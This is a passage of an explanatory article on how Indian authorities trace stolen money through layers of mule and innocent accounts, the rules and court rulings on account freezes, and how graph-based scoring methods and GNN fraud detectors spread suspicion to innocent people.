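Tracing stolen money from account to account doesn't require a score. When a victim reports a payment, the bank looks up the account that received it, which is the first layer. If the money has moved on, investigators turn to the accounts that received it next, which are the second layer. They continue until they reach money they can still stop, or until it has left the banks as cash, goods or cryptocurrency. Each layer is one hop, but the search only follows payments forward in time from the theft.

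The first layers usually consist of mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. According to AMLEGALS, an Indian law firm, some holders know what they are doing, while others were tricked by a fake job offer or the promise of a loan. But criminals and mules also spend money. If a mule buys groceries, the grocer is in the next layer, and a wholesaler the grocer pays is in the layer after that. By the third or fourth layer, the trail can easily run through people who only sold something to a stranger at the normal price.

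The authorities freeze accounts before questioning their owners because the money moves within minutes. In an example from India's Home Ministry, a mule account receives 97,000 rupees at 13:02 and transfers them out at 13:09. Another victim's 58,000 rupees arrive at 14:17, and 50,000 rupees leave five minutes later. An investigator who called each owner first would often be too late, and would sometimes alert the thief. The Madras High Court accepted this reasoning when it held that police need not notify an account holder before a freeze but must do so afterwards.

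### A shop in the third layer

Suppose a fraudster tricks a victim into sending 50,000 rupees to account A, which was empty. The holder of A sends all of it to account B, whose owner already had 50,000 rupees of his own there. He withdraws 96,000 rupees in cash and spends the last 4,000 on a phone. The shop that sold it had 396,000 rupees in its account and now has 400,000. (The figures are invented.)

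Accounts A and B are now empty, so the only money within reach is the shop's. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Rupees the shop cannot use | Rupees the shop can use | Rupees secured for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the whole account | 400,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Hold only the disputed sum | 4,000 | 396,000 | 4,000 |
| Hold nothing beyond the second layer | 0 | 400,000 | 0 |

Freezing the whole account locks up 100 rupees for every rupee in dispute and does nothing extra for this victim. It might protect the next victim, because a real mule account will probably receive more stolen money, but this is a much better reason to freeze account A than to freeze a phone shop's account.

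The layer limit protects the shop completely and costs the victim 4,000 rupees. But criminals who learnt of the limit could get around it by adding one more mule account. If the owner of B had sent the stolen 50,000 rupees to another mule, the money would have been beyond the limit, and the thief could have collected all of it.

Holding only the disputed sum is a reasonable compromise that also limits the harm along the whole trail. If investigators count each stolen rupee once, their holds cannot total more than 50,000 rupees, however many accounts they reach. Freezing whole accounts has no such limit, because the total depends on how much money the people along the trail have. Even the smaller hold may be unfair to the shop, which has already handed over a phone. If its 4,000 rupees go back to the victim, the shop bears the loss instead, though it is innocent too.

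Whole-account freezes can also change how people trade. Press reports from Thailand in September 2025 described small sellers whose accounts were frozen after scam money passed through them, and others who stopped taking bank transfers and asked for cash. The Thai authorities then moved towards holding the disputed sum instead of the whole account.

### Which rupees are the stolen ones?

Account B held equal amounts of stolen and honest money, so it is not obvious that the 4,000 rupees it paid the shop were stolen. Cryptocurrency made this question more pressing, because anyone can follow payments on a public ledger and exchanges must decide which coins to refuse. Three rules compete:

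- Poison: any stolen money in an account taints the whole balance and everything the account later pays out.
- Haircut: each payment contains the same proportion of stolen money as the account it leaves.
- First in, first out (FIFO): money leaves an account in the order it arrived. English law has applied this rule to bank accounts since Clayton's Case in 1816.

Suppose the shop pays 100,000 rupees to a wholesaler who already has 900,000, and the wholesaler then pays 20,000 to a driver whose account was empty. The table shows how many rupees in each account are tainted at the end under each rule.

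| Account | Final balance | Poison | Haircut | FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Wholesaler | 980,000 | 980,000 | 490 | 0 |
| Driver | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Under the haircut rule, half the money in B counts as stolen, so the shop received 2,000 stolen rupees. These make up 0.5% of the shop's balance, so its payment of 100,000 rupees passes 500 stolen rupees to the wholesaler, and the driver's wages contain 10.

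Under FIFO, the legitimate 50,000 rupees in B arrived first and left first, as part of the cash withdrawal, so the last 4,000 were all stolen. Once those 4,000 entered the shop's account, the shop would have to pay out 396,000 rupees before any of them reached somebody else.

The poison rule taints the most money. A theft of 50,000 rupees has tainted 1.3 million, and the figure will grow with every payment the three accounts make. The rule would also be easy to abuse, since anyone could taint a competitor's entire balance by sending it a few stolen rupees. The haircut rule reaches the same accounts, but the tainted total stays at 2,000 rupees. The tainted shares shrink without ever reaching zero, so someone has to choose a minimum below which they no longer matter.

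FIFO reaches the fewest accounts, but its result depends on the order of payments. If the owner of B had bought the phone before he withdrew the cash, the shop's 4,000 rupees would have been clean. A thief who understands the rule can choose the order, which the shop has no way of knowing.

A whole-account freeze treats the shop's balance as the poison rule would. India's official procedure uses something close to the other two rules, though only to divide money among victims after a freeze. In one of its examples, three victims' payments reach an account that held 873 rupees:

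| Victim | Paid in | Paid out before the next victim's money arrived | Returned to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97,000 | 97,000 | 0 |
| Second | 58,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Third | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

Strict FIFO would give nearly the same answer, with 8,873 rupees for the second victim. The initial holds were much less accurate because the bank placed them in the order the victims complained. The third victim complained last, when only 3,873 rupees of the balance remained unclaimed. An automatic hold can therefore attribute money to the wrong person even when it stops the correct amount.

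In the procedure's other example, five victims pay in a total of 253,769 rupees before 47,226 rupees leave. The ministry considers this money too mixed to tell apart, so it applies the haircut rule and returns about 81% of each victim's loss. Under FIFO, the first victim would bear the entire 47,226-rupee shortfall and get back 38,100 rupees instead of 69,447.

### How India's reporting system places holds

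India's Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System has connected police forces with banks and payment companies since 2021. A victim calls the number 1930 or files a complaint online. A police officer checks that the complaint describes a financial cybercrime and submits it. The system notifies the bank that received the money. That bank holds whatever remains of the reported sum and records where the rest went. The system then notifies the next bank, and this repeats until all the money has been traced or has left the financial system.

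An officer checks the complaint that starts the search, but nobody has to decide whether each later account holder took part in the fraud. Similarly, in the NSA's two-hop programme, software requested the second hop automatically.

By November 2025, the system had kept 76.5 billion rupees from criminals, about 14% of the 529.7 billion that victims had reported. That is a substantial achievement when money moves so quickly, but victims had got back only 1.67 billion rupees, about 2% of the amount saved. The ministry listed inappropriate holds among the problems it needed to address. It did not say how many of the affected account holders were innocent, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision.

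*Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes one such hold. Kushwaha, an advocate, was advising an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank had blocked more than 1.35 million rupees in two accounts. The bank said only that it was following directions from the cyber police in Mumbai, after a complaint by a man in Gujarat. The payments turned out to be in layers 9 and 10 of the trail. One was an advance from a genuine client and the other a transfer from the firm's own account.

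If every account in a trail passed its money to two others, layer 10 would contain 512 accounts, and 50,000 stolen rupees split evenly among them would leave less than 100 rupees in each. A hold of 1.35 million rupees at that layer suggests either a very large theft or a system that treats each whole payment as disputed when only part of it was stolen. If the firm had only moved the client's advance between its own accounts, the system may also have held the same money twice.

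Kushwaha writes that "thousands" of unconnected people have their accounts frozen every day, but offers no data. The Kochi case is good evidence that the system can reach deep into ordinary trade, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

### The Home Ministry's 2026 procedure

According to Kushwaha, entire accounts used to be frozen over disputes of as little as 10 rupees. Under a procedure the Home Ministry issued on 2 January 2026, banks must now normally hold only the reported sum. Courts have helped to circulate the procedure, as in the Meghalaya High Court's *SOP for National Cybercrime Reporting Portal* (2026).

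If an account no longer contains enough money, the procedure lets the bank mark it so that money arriving later is held too, but only in the first layer. It sets no layer limit for ordinary holds on a disputed sum.

The procedure also protects some hubs. Payment companies keep pooled accounts that hold money for many merchants, and police should normally avoid suspending them. Banks list these accounts so that the system can recognise them. For online orders, the seller cancels the sale and holds the money if the goods have not been sent, or reports the delivery details if the customer already has the goods.

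A busy shop's bank account does not get the same protection as a pooled account. If several complaints name an account, the bank must suspend its digital services, and the owner has to bank in person at a branch. This is reasonable for a mule account, but it also penalises anyone who takes many payments. Suppose one payment in 10,000 leads back to a fraud complaint. A shop that takes 6,000 payments a month can expect about seven of these a year, and has a 99% chance of at least two. For someone who receives ten payments a month, the chance of two in a year is about 1 in 14,000. The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence unless the bank compares it with the number of payments the account receives.

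An account holder can challenge a hold through the bank, which has seven days to check the customer's explanation and, if satisfied, pass the complaint on. The investigating officer then has 15 days to respond, a district officer has another 15 to review the decision, and the police have two days to carry out the decision. These steps can take 39 days even if the account holder causes no delay. That wait is a nuisance for a shop with 4,000 rupees on hold, but it could put a shop out of business if its whole account is frozen.

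A contested hold can lapse after 90 days if the police give no lawful direction to continue it, but they can ask for up to 90 more days. Kushwaha says this limit applies to sums under 50,000 rupees, whereas the procedure applies it to contested holds. The limit doesn't help an owner who never learns how to complain. Kushwaha points out that customers usually discover a hold when a payment fails, and that the procedure is an administrative instruction without the force of a statute. The officer who placed the hold may be in another state, thousands of kilometres away.

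### What the courts have allowed

Indian courts have often found account freezes excessive, but they disagree about who may order them. Section 106 of the country's criminal procedure code lets police seize suspicious property, while section 107 requires a magistrate's order.

In January 2026, the Delhi High Court ruled on the case of a jeweller whose banks had acted on official requests (*Malabar Gold and Diamond Limited & Ors. versus Union of India*, 2026). According to SCC Online (2026), the court held that police cannot freeze bank accounts under section 106 and need a magistrate's order under section 107. It also found blanket freezes on people who are neither accused nor suspected to be arbitrary and unconstitutional. The ruling strongly protects account holders, but stolen money may stay in an account for only seven minutes, which is hardly enough time for a magistrate to issue an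 order.

The Allahabad High Court took a middle position, letting police use section 106 to hold a stated sum but not to block an account (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*). Police in Karnataka had traced 36,000 rupees to an account held by Ritesh Yadav, a supplier of building materials, and the freeze on that account then spread to his accounts at other banks. In August 2026 the court ordered the bank to hold the 36,000 rupees and release the rest.

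In Yadav's case, suspicion had begun to spread to accounts because of who owned them rather than where the money had gone. The Home Ministry's procedure makes this easier, because a bank that holds a sum must also report the customer's other accounts. An investigator may have good reason to look at those other accounts, but they are not further layers of the trail unless stolen money moved into them.

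The Allahabad court said it had been "flooded" with petitions to unfreeze accounts. But petitions are a poor measure of how often the system is wrong, because a street seller with 4,000 rupees on hold is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

The Calcutta High Court has ruled against account freezes from both the police portal and a bank. *Calcutta High Court Says MHA Cybercrime Portal Complaint Alone Not Enough* (Shivam Y.) describes a May 2026 ruling that ordered a bank to unfreeze a technology company's accounts because no magistrate had authorised the freeze. *'Money Mule' Suspicion Cannot Justify Account Freeze* (Das, 2026) reports that in September the court ordered the State Bank of India to release a businessman's account, holding that the central bank's guidance on monitoring money mules does not specifically authorise banks to freeze accounts on mere suspicion.

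Account holders do not always win in that court. On 23 October, one of its judges refused to unfreeze the account of a shop in West Bengal, according to the order in the shop's appeal, *Tejhati Fl On Shop vs The Central Bank Of India & Ors* (Mukherjee, 2026). Police in Bengaluru, in southern India, had traced 89,415 rupees to the shop from a fraud of 175,799 rupees. About half of the victim's loss had reached one account. This is a stronger reason for suspicion than the 4,000 rupees in the phone shop's case, though a large sale would look the same.

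Other courts have also disagreed about whether a bank can act on its own suspicion. The Kerala High Court allowed this in November 2025, but for at most three months and only if the bank told the customer and the police the same day. Fox Mandal's *Unilateral Freezing of Bank Accounts Held Arbitrary and Unlawful* describes a case in which the Allahabad court held that banks cannot act as investigators without legal authority, and ordered one to pay 50,000 rupees in costs.

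### The Reserve Bank's time limits

On 4 August 2026, India's Supreme Court told the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank, to write a standard procedure for mule accounts. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* describes the underlying case, which concerns fraudsters who pose as officials and pretend to arrest their victims by video. In one investigation, federal police identified 238 victims and tracked 67 first-layer accounts. Some of these accounts evidently received money from several victims, which supports blocking a proven mule account completely.

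The Supreme Court also recorded that the authorities had restored 180.5 million rupees in 36,290 cases, an average of about 5,000 rupees each. It asked how many account holders had complained about freezes and how many complaints the authorities had settled. The answers could give the first official indication of how often holds are wrong, but they would leave out everyone who did not complain.

The Reserve Bank published a draft in September under which banks would place holds immediately and customers would get 20 days to explain the payment, as Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reported. The bank would then have 10 days to examine the explanation, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). If it was not satisfied, it would refer the case to the police, who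 would have 30 days to obtain a legal order.

These periods add up to 60 days, which was also the draft's overall limit on a hold unless the police gave further instructions. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts* (2026) adds that banks could restrict a whole account only as a last resort. But the rules would cover any payment of 1,000 rupees or more that a bank's monitoring systems, including machine-learning tools, had flagged. With such a low threshold, the phone shop could face a hold even if no victim had complained.

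A shop with a receipt would fare better under the draft than under the Home Ministry's procedure. If the shop explained the sale on the first day, the bank would have to decide within 10 days, and remove the hold at once if the explanation was satisfactory. But the draft covers holds that a bank places on its own suspicion, while the ministry's procedure mainly covers holds that start from a victim's complaint to the police.

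The Reserve Bank changed its draft rules in response to comments and issued the final version on 27 November, so the September limits should be read as proposals. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports that the final rules allow temporary holds on amounts or accounts at six categories of banks, and that these banks may adopt the rules before July 2027. The rules cover "highly suspicious" transactions and extend to terrorist financing, according to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

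The final rules seem to supply the explicit authority that the Calcutta court found missing in September. Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, notes that urban co-operative banks can now place holds based on their own assessment, and doubts that they can all use this power fairly. The concern seems justified, because a small bank sees the payment into its customer's account but may know nothing about the accounts the money passed through earlier. It could easily mistake a busy shop's account for a mule account.

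## How do machine-learned scores spread suspicion through a graph?

Scoring software can pass suspicion from one person to the next without an investigator deciding to follow a call or payment between them, because it calculates the score of each phone or account partly from its neighbours.

The idea of spreading suspicion through a graph is older than modern machine learning. Macskassy and Provost described "suspicion scoring", which ranks people by their estimated likelihood of being malicious, in *Classification in Networked Data* (2007). They noted that phone companies had been using indirect, two-hop links to known fraudulent accounts for more than a decade.

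### Four ways to calculate a score

Take five phones from the smuggling example: the takeaway restaurant (D), its delivery rider (G) and its three customers (H, I and J). Suppose an analyst believed the flag on the rider, so the police files wrongly list the rider as a smuggler. The police have also investigated customer J and correctly cleared him. A smuggler has the label 1 and an innocent person has the label 0. Nobody has investigated the takeaway or the other two customers, so the software starts their scores at 0 but may change them.

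The simplest method gives each of them the average of their neighbours' labels, weighted by the number of calls. If w_ij is the number of calls between phones i and j, and s_j is the score of phone j, then

s_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j / Σ_j w_ij

Thirty of the takeaway's 36 calls were with the rider, so its score is 30/36, or 0.83. The customers phoned only the takeaway, which started at 0, so their scores stay at 0.

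Label propagation, the second method, repeats this averaging until the scores settle, keeping the known labels fixed. The first round in the table is the simple neighbour average.

| Round | Rider G (wrong label) | Takeaway D | Customer H | Customer I | Customer J (cleared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |
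| 3 | 1 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 |

With the correct label on the rider, every score would have stayed at 0. The wrong label gives the takeaway and two of its customers a score of 0.91, although one of them, customer I, called only once, to order food. If the police had not cleared J, the takeaway and all three customers would have ended at 1, because nothing in the graph would have lowered their scores. If the software ignored the weights and counted each edge once, however many calls it stood for, the three scores of 0.91 would instead settle at 0.5.

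Macskassy and Provost explain what the score measures, using a phone network with known fraudulent and known legitimate accounts. A random walk starts at an account and moves along links, choosing busier ones more often. The account's score is the chance that the walk reaches a known fraudulent account before a known legitimate one. Here, a score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of reaching the rider before J, not a 91% chance of being a smuggler.

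Personalised PageRank, the third method, also uses a random walk, but the walk starts from the suspect. At each step the walker follows a random call or, with probability r, jumps back to the seed. A phone's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

s_i = r × seed_i + (1 − r) Σ_j s_j w_ij / W_j

W_j is the total number of calls on phone j, and seed_i is 1 for the seed and 0 for everyone else. This formula divides by the total calls of the phone that passes the score on, whereas label propagation divides by those of the phone that receives it. The score that the takeaway passes on is therefore split among its contacts. With the rider as the seed and r at 0.15, a common setting, the rider scores 47.5%, the takeaway 45.9%, and customers J, H and I score 3.3%, 2.2% and 1.1%. If the takeaway had a thousand customers, the same few percent would be split among all of them.

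This protects a hub's customers much better, but not the hub itself, which scores highly because every walk in the neighbourhood passes through it. The ranking of the customers is also odd. J comes first because he orders most often, and the basic method cannot take into account that the police cleared him.

*Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches* (2011) proves that random walks with restarts, belief propagation (in which nodes exchange estimates) and semi-supervised learning (which includes label propagation) lead to similar mathematics. But the police's choice of method still matters to a customer who scores 0.91 under one and 0.02 under another.

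The fourth method, the graph neural network (GNN), works with more than labels. Each phone starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as calls per day and the share made at night. In each round, or layer, the network mixes a phone's list with its neighbours' lists, an operation known as message passing. One common form is

new h_i = σ(A h_i + B Σ_j a_ij h_j)

Here h_i is the list for phone i, and a_ij is the weight of neighbour j. A and B are tables of numbers, and σ is a simple function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. After two layers, a phone's list reflects every phone within two hops. A last step turns the list into a score. Training adjusts A, B and sometimes the neighbour weights to make the scores match the labels of past cases.

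### The assumption that linked people are alike

The first three methods depend on homophily, the tendency of similar people to be in contact. A GNN can learn a different pattern if its training data contain one, but mixing neighbours' lists still tends to make linked people look alike.

An obvious measure of homophily is the share of edges that join two people with the same label. When targets are rare, this figure is high even if people link up at random. If 1% of people are targets, 98% of random edges join people with the same label, nearly all of them pairs of innocent people. A better measure subtracts what chance would produce:

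homophily = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Homophily is 1 if everybody links only to their own kind, 0 if links are random, and negative if people link mostly to the other kind. In the ten-phone example, five of the nine edges, or 56%, join people with the same label. Four of the 18 edge ends belong to the smuggler and his supplier, so the share expected by chance is (4/18)² + (14/18)², or 65%. Homophily is therefore about −0.29. The two criminals never phone each other, because the cousin carries their messages. A neighbour average that started from the smuggler would raise the scores of the cousin, the dentist and the takeaway before the supplier's.

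Even when homophily is strong, most contacts can be innocent. For example, only eight of the 1,600 people around a known smuggler were smugglers.

*Cautious Collective Classification* (McDowell, Gupta and Aha, 2009) included one data set that broke the neighbour average's assumption that linked nodes tend to be of the same type. It consisted of university web pages, which tended to link to pages of a different type. On this data set, the neighbour average became less accurate when it was given more correct labels, and its accuracy fell below that of always guessing the most common type.

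### How learning changes the errors

A hop limit is easy to state and check because a phone is either within two hops of the seed or not, but a score fades gradually. With r at 0.15, a PageRank walker has a 61% chance of taking at least three steps before jumping back, so some suspicion travels past the second hop. Whether this suspicion gets anyone flagged depends on the threshold and settings that few people outside the technical team will ever see. If the police flag everyone above 0.9, they flag the takeaway after three rounds of label propagation, and customers H and I as well after four.

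A two-layer GNN scores a person using only data from within two hops, but an error in its training data can affect scores anywhere in the graph. Suppose the files wrongly list several delivery riders as smugglers. The network may learn that dozens of short calls to one restaurant are a sign of smuggling, and then give high scores to riders in another city who have no path connecting them to the first group. Correcting the files will not help those riders until somebody retrains the network.

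The reasons for suspicion also become harder to find. After a hop search, an analyst can point to the path from rider to takeaway to customer and judge how strong it is as evidence, but a score of 0.91 comes with no path. The analyst could remove the rider's label, run the calculation again and see the score fall to 0, but in a real graph with thousands of labels, finding the one responsible could take many runs.

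Training labels come from past investigations, which covered people somebody already suspected. A smuggler the police never noticed counts as innocent, so the software learns that this smuggler's habits are harmless. Testing usually relies on the same files, which hides the problem. Suppose the software flags 100 people and the files list 90 of them as smugglers. If the files are wrong about 10 of those 90, the test counts these errors as correct and reports 90% precision. The real figure is 80%, or higher if some of the other ten people are smugglers the police missed.

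Loops cause another error. In the third round of the table, the takeaway's score rises from 0.833 to 0.903 because its customers' scores have risen. The only evidence against those customers was their link to the takeaway, so the increase counts the suspicion of the takeaway a second time, much as with the three brothers' calls to the caterer.

Belief propagation avoids this direct echo because a node's message to a neighbour leaves out what that neighbour sent it. The result is exact on a graph without loops. But if three friends all phone one another, suspicion can go round the triangle and return to its source through the other friend. An exact calculation is seldom possible. According to Macskassy and Provost, adding up every combination of labels for about 400 unknown people would involve more terms than there are atoms in the visible universe. Software therefore has to approximate,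 which is hardest on dense graphs with many short loops. On artificial data with many links, McDowell and colleagues found that belief propagation got only 21.5% of labels right at first, and 69.7% after they chose its training settings more carefully.

Learning can also reduce errors. A program that receives the number of contacts as an input can learn that a call from a hub means very little, so nobody has to list the hubs by hand. It can also weigh evidence from outside the graph. The rider's calls cluster around mealtimes, and a model trained on enough correctly labeled riders would lower the score for that reason. These gains depend on suitable training examples. McDowell and colleagues had one set of links that looked highly informative on average but gave erratic results. They suspected that a few pages with very many links had dominated the training and made the model unreliable for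 pages with few links.

### When does scoring people together help?

Research on these errors began with an encouraging result about collective inference, in which software scores linked nodes together so that each score depends on the others. In 2004, Jensen, Neville and Gallagher tested the method in *Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification*, trying to predict where in the cell the proteins of 1,243 yeast genes are found. The links were 1,734 known interactions between the proteins.

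| Information used for each gene | Number of inputs | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own functions | 13 | 44.6% |
| Also the functions of genes one link away | 26 | 43.9% |
| Also the functions of genes two links away | 39 | 45.5% |
| Its own functions and the estimated locations of its neighbours | 14 | 30.6% |

Adding facts about the neighbours barely helped, while adding the software's guesses about them removed almost a third of the errors. The researchers explained that a neighbour's estimated label summarises in one input that neighbour's functions and, through them, something of the wider graph. A model with 39 inputs has far more to learn from the same few genes and learns much of it badly. In artificial data where linked nodes were no more alike than others, collective inference did no better or worse than ignoring the links.

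The conditions were favorable, however. The researchers kept the share of positive labels in the artificial data between 40% and 60%, whereas a search for smugglers might have one target in 100,000. The error also depended on how many labels were known. When only 10% of the genes had known locations, the error on the rest rose to 36%.

Bilgic and Getoor (2009) warned that simple methods such as label propagation can make a misclassification worse by spreading it, and that more complex methods can misclassify a whole set of nodes together. They proposed having the software prompt a person for the correct labels of a few well-chosen nodes as it runs.

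Errors spread most in graphs with few known labels. Pfeiffer, Neville and Bennett (2014), in *Composite Likelihood Data Augmentation for Within-Network Statistical Relational Learning*, cite earlier evidence of "over propagation error" in such graphs. The software learns how much weight to give neighbours' labels from the part of the graph where those labels are known. It then applies the same weight in the rest of the graph, where the neighbours' labels are only its own predictions. In the 2014 paper's own analysis, these predictions often ended up nearly all the same.

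Retraining on those guesses makes matters worse. Pfeiffer, Neville and Bennett (2015), in *Overcoming Relational Learning Biases to Accurately Predict Preferences in Large Scale Networks*, found that retraining generally pushed every prediction towards a single answer. In a network of DVDs where they could set how common the positive label was, the software underestimated the label when it was rare and overestimated it when it was common. Targets are rare in most searches for criminals, so this error would be more likely to clear everyone, including the targets, than to flag everyone.

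Their remedy was to hold the predictions to the observed base rate. If 10% of the known labels are positive, the software ranks all the unknown nodes after each round and shifts their scores until exactly 10% lie above one half. This corrects the number of people the software flags, but it doesn't change their ranking. It also assumes that the people with known labels are a fair sample, which people in police files are not. If one in five people the police investigated turned out to be a smuggler, the same correction would label 10 million people in a country of 50 million as smugglers.

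McDowell and colleagues tried to stop errors from spreading in the first place. Their "cautious" version of collective inference works as follows:

1. Score every unknown node from its own characteristics, and record how confident each prediction is.
2. Score them all again, using neighbours only where their labels are known for certain.
3. Accept the most confident 10% of the predictions, treat the others as missing, and score everyone again.
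4. Accept the top 20%, then 30%, and so on until the software is using them all. A prediction accepted in one round can change or drop out in the next.

As a precaution during training, they tested the model on graphs where it had to rely on estimated labels, as it would in use, before deciding how much weight to give neighbours.

On artificial data with 10% of labels known, the cautious method was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. The advantage grew to 20 points when the nodes' own characteristics were weak predictors of their labels, because first guesses are least accurate then. It almost disappeared when half the labels were known. The amount of caution mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The cautious method was no more accurate on a data set of terrorist incidents, where linked incidents were hardly more alike than unlinked ones.

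For investigators, the main weakness of this remedy is that it treats known labels as certain. In the takeaway example, the rider's label comes from the police files, so the software would use it in the first pass, before any predicted label. The remedy protects against the software's doubtful predictions, but not against mistakes in the records.

Passing on scores keeps some uncertainty that firm labels discard. If the software turned every score above one half into a 1, the takeaway and customers H and I would all become full suspects after two rounds. However, *Empirical comparison of "hard" and "soft" label propagation for relational classification* found that neither approach was consistently better, on artificial or real data.

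### Innocent shoppers at a fraudulent store

In *PromoGuardian*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test of a fraud-detection GNN on live data, working with Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. They looked for people who abuse promotions, either by buying up discounted goods to resell or by placing orders so that a local dealer can collect cashback. Organisers often recruit friends and relatives, who also use the platform for their ordinary shopping.

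The software creates an edge between two customers if they bought the same product on the same day and had something else in common, such as the store, the delivery driver or the type of coupon. Customers linked this way may never have had any contact. If 200 people buy the same milk through one store on the same day, this rule creates 19,900 edges among them.

Every customer starts with an identical list of numbers, so the network can tell customers apart only by their links. It combines the neighbours' lists, giving more weight to closer ties, and then picks out the 1.2% of customers whose results look most like fraud. They become seeds. (A fixed percentage always produces seeds, even in a week without any fraud.) Suspicion then spreads from each seed i to its neighbours through the score

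p_ij = Σ_r a_ij w_r,ij

where a_ij is the weight the network gives to the tie and w_r,ij is the weight of each kind of link r between the two customers. If p_ij is above 0.65, the software flags customer j as well. Nothing in the formula depends on whether j bought one carton of milk or fifty.

In a week of test data, PromoGuardian flagged about 94,000 customers with a precision of 91%. The published counts allow a closer look:

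| Customers flagged | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already labelled | 65,006 | 356 | 99.5% |
| Not yet labelled | 20,979 | 8,075 | 72% |
| All | 85,985 | 8,431 | 91% |

The 91% comes largely from finding people Meituan had already identified. Among newly suspected customers, more than one flag in four was wrong. Li and colleagues estimated that figure by scaling up from 100 groups of customers that Meituan's staff had checked by hand.

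Some of the existing labels came from 315 cases, mostly reported by delivery drivers and dealers, that involved 5,373 people. Others came from an older machine-learning model, and staff checked only samples of its results. The new model therefore learnt partly from the old model's labels, and the test counts any mistakes the staff missed as correct answers.

To find out why the software flagged innocent people, Li and colleagues examined the ten largest groups of false positives, each made up of customers of one store. Real fraud had occurred at all ten stores, and the innocent customers looked guilty because they had shopped there too. Of these customers, 92% had bought the popular products that the fraudsters were after, and most had made fewer than five purchases in the period. Ten large groups can't represent all 8,431 false positives, though, and small stores may produce other kinds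 of errors.

Few of the wrongly flagged customers were harmed. Before it blocks anything, Meituan applies a second set of rules based on how much and how often a customer buys, and those rules rated only 479 of the false positives as a medium risk. This shows how other evidence can stop a wrong flag before it does harm. The figure is weaker evidence of how well the rules work, because staff had judged these customers innocent partly by the same two things.

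Nobody knew the true answers during a week of live use, so Li and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the same rules rated the customer as risky. The resulting precision of 93% measures agreement between two parts of Meituan's system. On this basis, the platform blocked about 73,000 purchases a day and avoided daily losses of about $28,000, or 38 cents per purchase. Because this saving is so small, even mildly annoying a wrongly blocked customer could cost the platform more than the average block saves.

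The software also missed about 30% of fraudsters. Of those, 85% belonged to groups of fewer than ten, which left too faint a pattern in the graph. The older model could catch them because it looked at each customer's own purchases. This is a strong argument for using both links and purchases as evidence, since a method based on links alone can miss a small, careful ring while flagging the customers of a busy store.

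### Edges that a language model reads out of text

Investigators also have witness statements, intelligence reports and years of messages, which a language model can turn into a graph. For example, it can turn the sentence "Karim's brother introduced him to the accountant" into an edge between Karim and a particular accountant. This edge is an interpretation of the text, whereas a call record at least shows that two phones were in contact. The model may take "him" for the wrong man, overlook a word such as "denied", or treat an informant's guess as a fact. It may also make an entity resolution error by choosing the wrong accountant.

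Rare relationships create the same difficulty as rare targets. Suppose a set of reports names 100 people. They form 4,950 pairs, and 100 of those pairs really know each other. A model that finds 90% of the real relationships and invents one for just 1% of the other pairs will produce 90 true edges and about 48 false ones, so only 65% of its edges are real. If the errors are unrelated, both edges on a two-hop path are real 42% of the time, and all three edges on a three-hop path only 27% of the time. (These rates are invented. Real ones will vary with the language, the type of document and the relationship in question.)

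The errors are often related. If four reports copy one informant's claim, the model may extract the same false edge four times, and software that weights edges by how often they appear will treat it as a close tie. A GNN receives this edge in the same form as a recorded phone call. Unless the program stores the original sentence with every edge, an analyst who doubts a score cannot see that it rests on one person's remark.

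### How a good test result can hide low precision

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all people whom the software classifies correctly. When targets are rare, this figure mostly counts innocent people whom nobody would have suspected. Li and colleagues compared PromoGuardian with five other methods on the same week of data:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Share of fraudsters caught |
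|---|---|---|---|
| PromoGuardian | 99.2% | 91.1% | 69.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 95.6% | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| FRAUDAR | 98.5% | 46.7% | 47.7% |
| GFDN | 90.2% | 32.3% | 43.1% |
| DiG-In-GNN | 96.1% | 17.3% | 16.5% |
| COFRAUD | 96.0% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

COFRAUD had a reported accuracy of 96%, but six out of every seven people it flagged were innocent. Fraudsters made up about 1.5% of Meituan's users, so a program that never flagged anyone would be 98.5% accurate. The reported accuracy figures are also doubtful, because the published counts imply that GraphSAGE made about 115,000 mistakes and COFRAUD about 242,000, yet GraphSAGE is listed as less accurate.

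The precision figures are more useful, and they vary widely even among GNNs such as PromoGuardian, GraphSAGE and DiG-In-GNN. The comparison favours PromoGuardian, which its developers designed for this kind of fraud, while COFRAUD was meant for fake reviews and DiG-In-GNN could use only three of the eight kinds of link. The errors still support the claim that a learned model can discount hubs. FRAUDAR and GFDN, which look for unusually dense groups, wrongly flagged legitimate dealers and buyers of popular products. PromoGuardian made fewer such mistakes because it considered when and where people bought.

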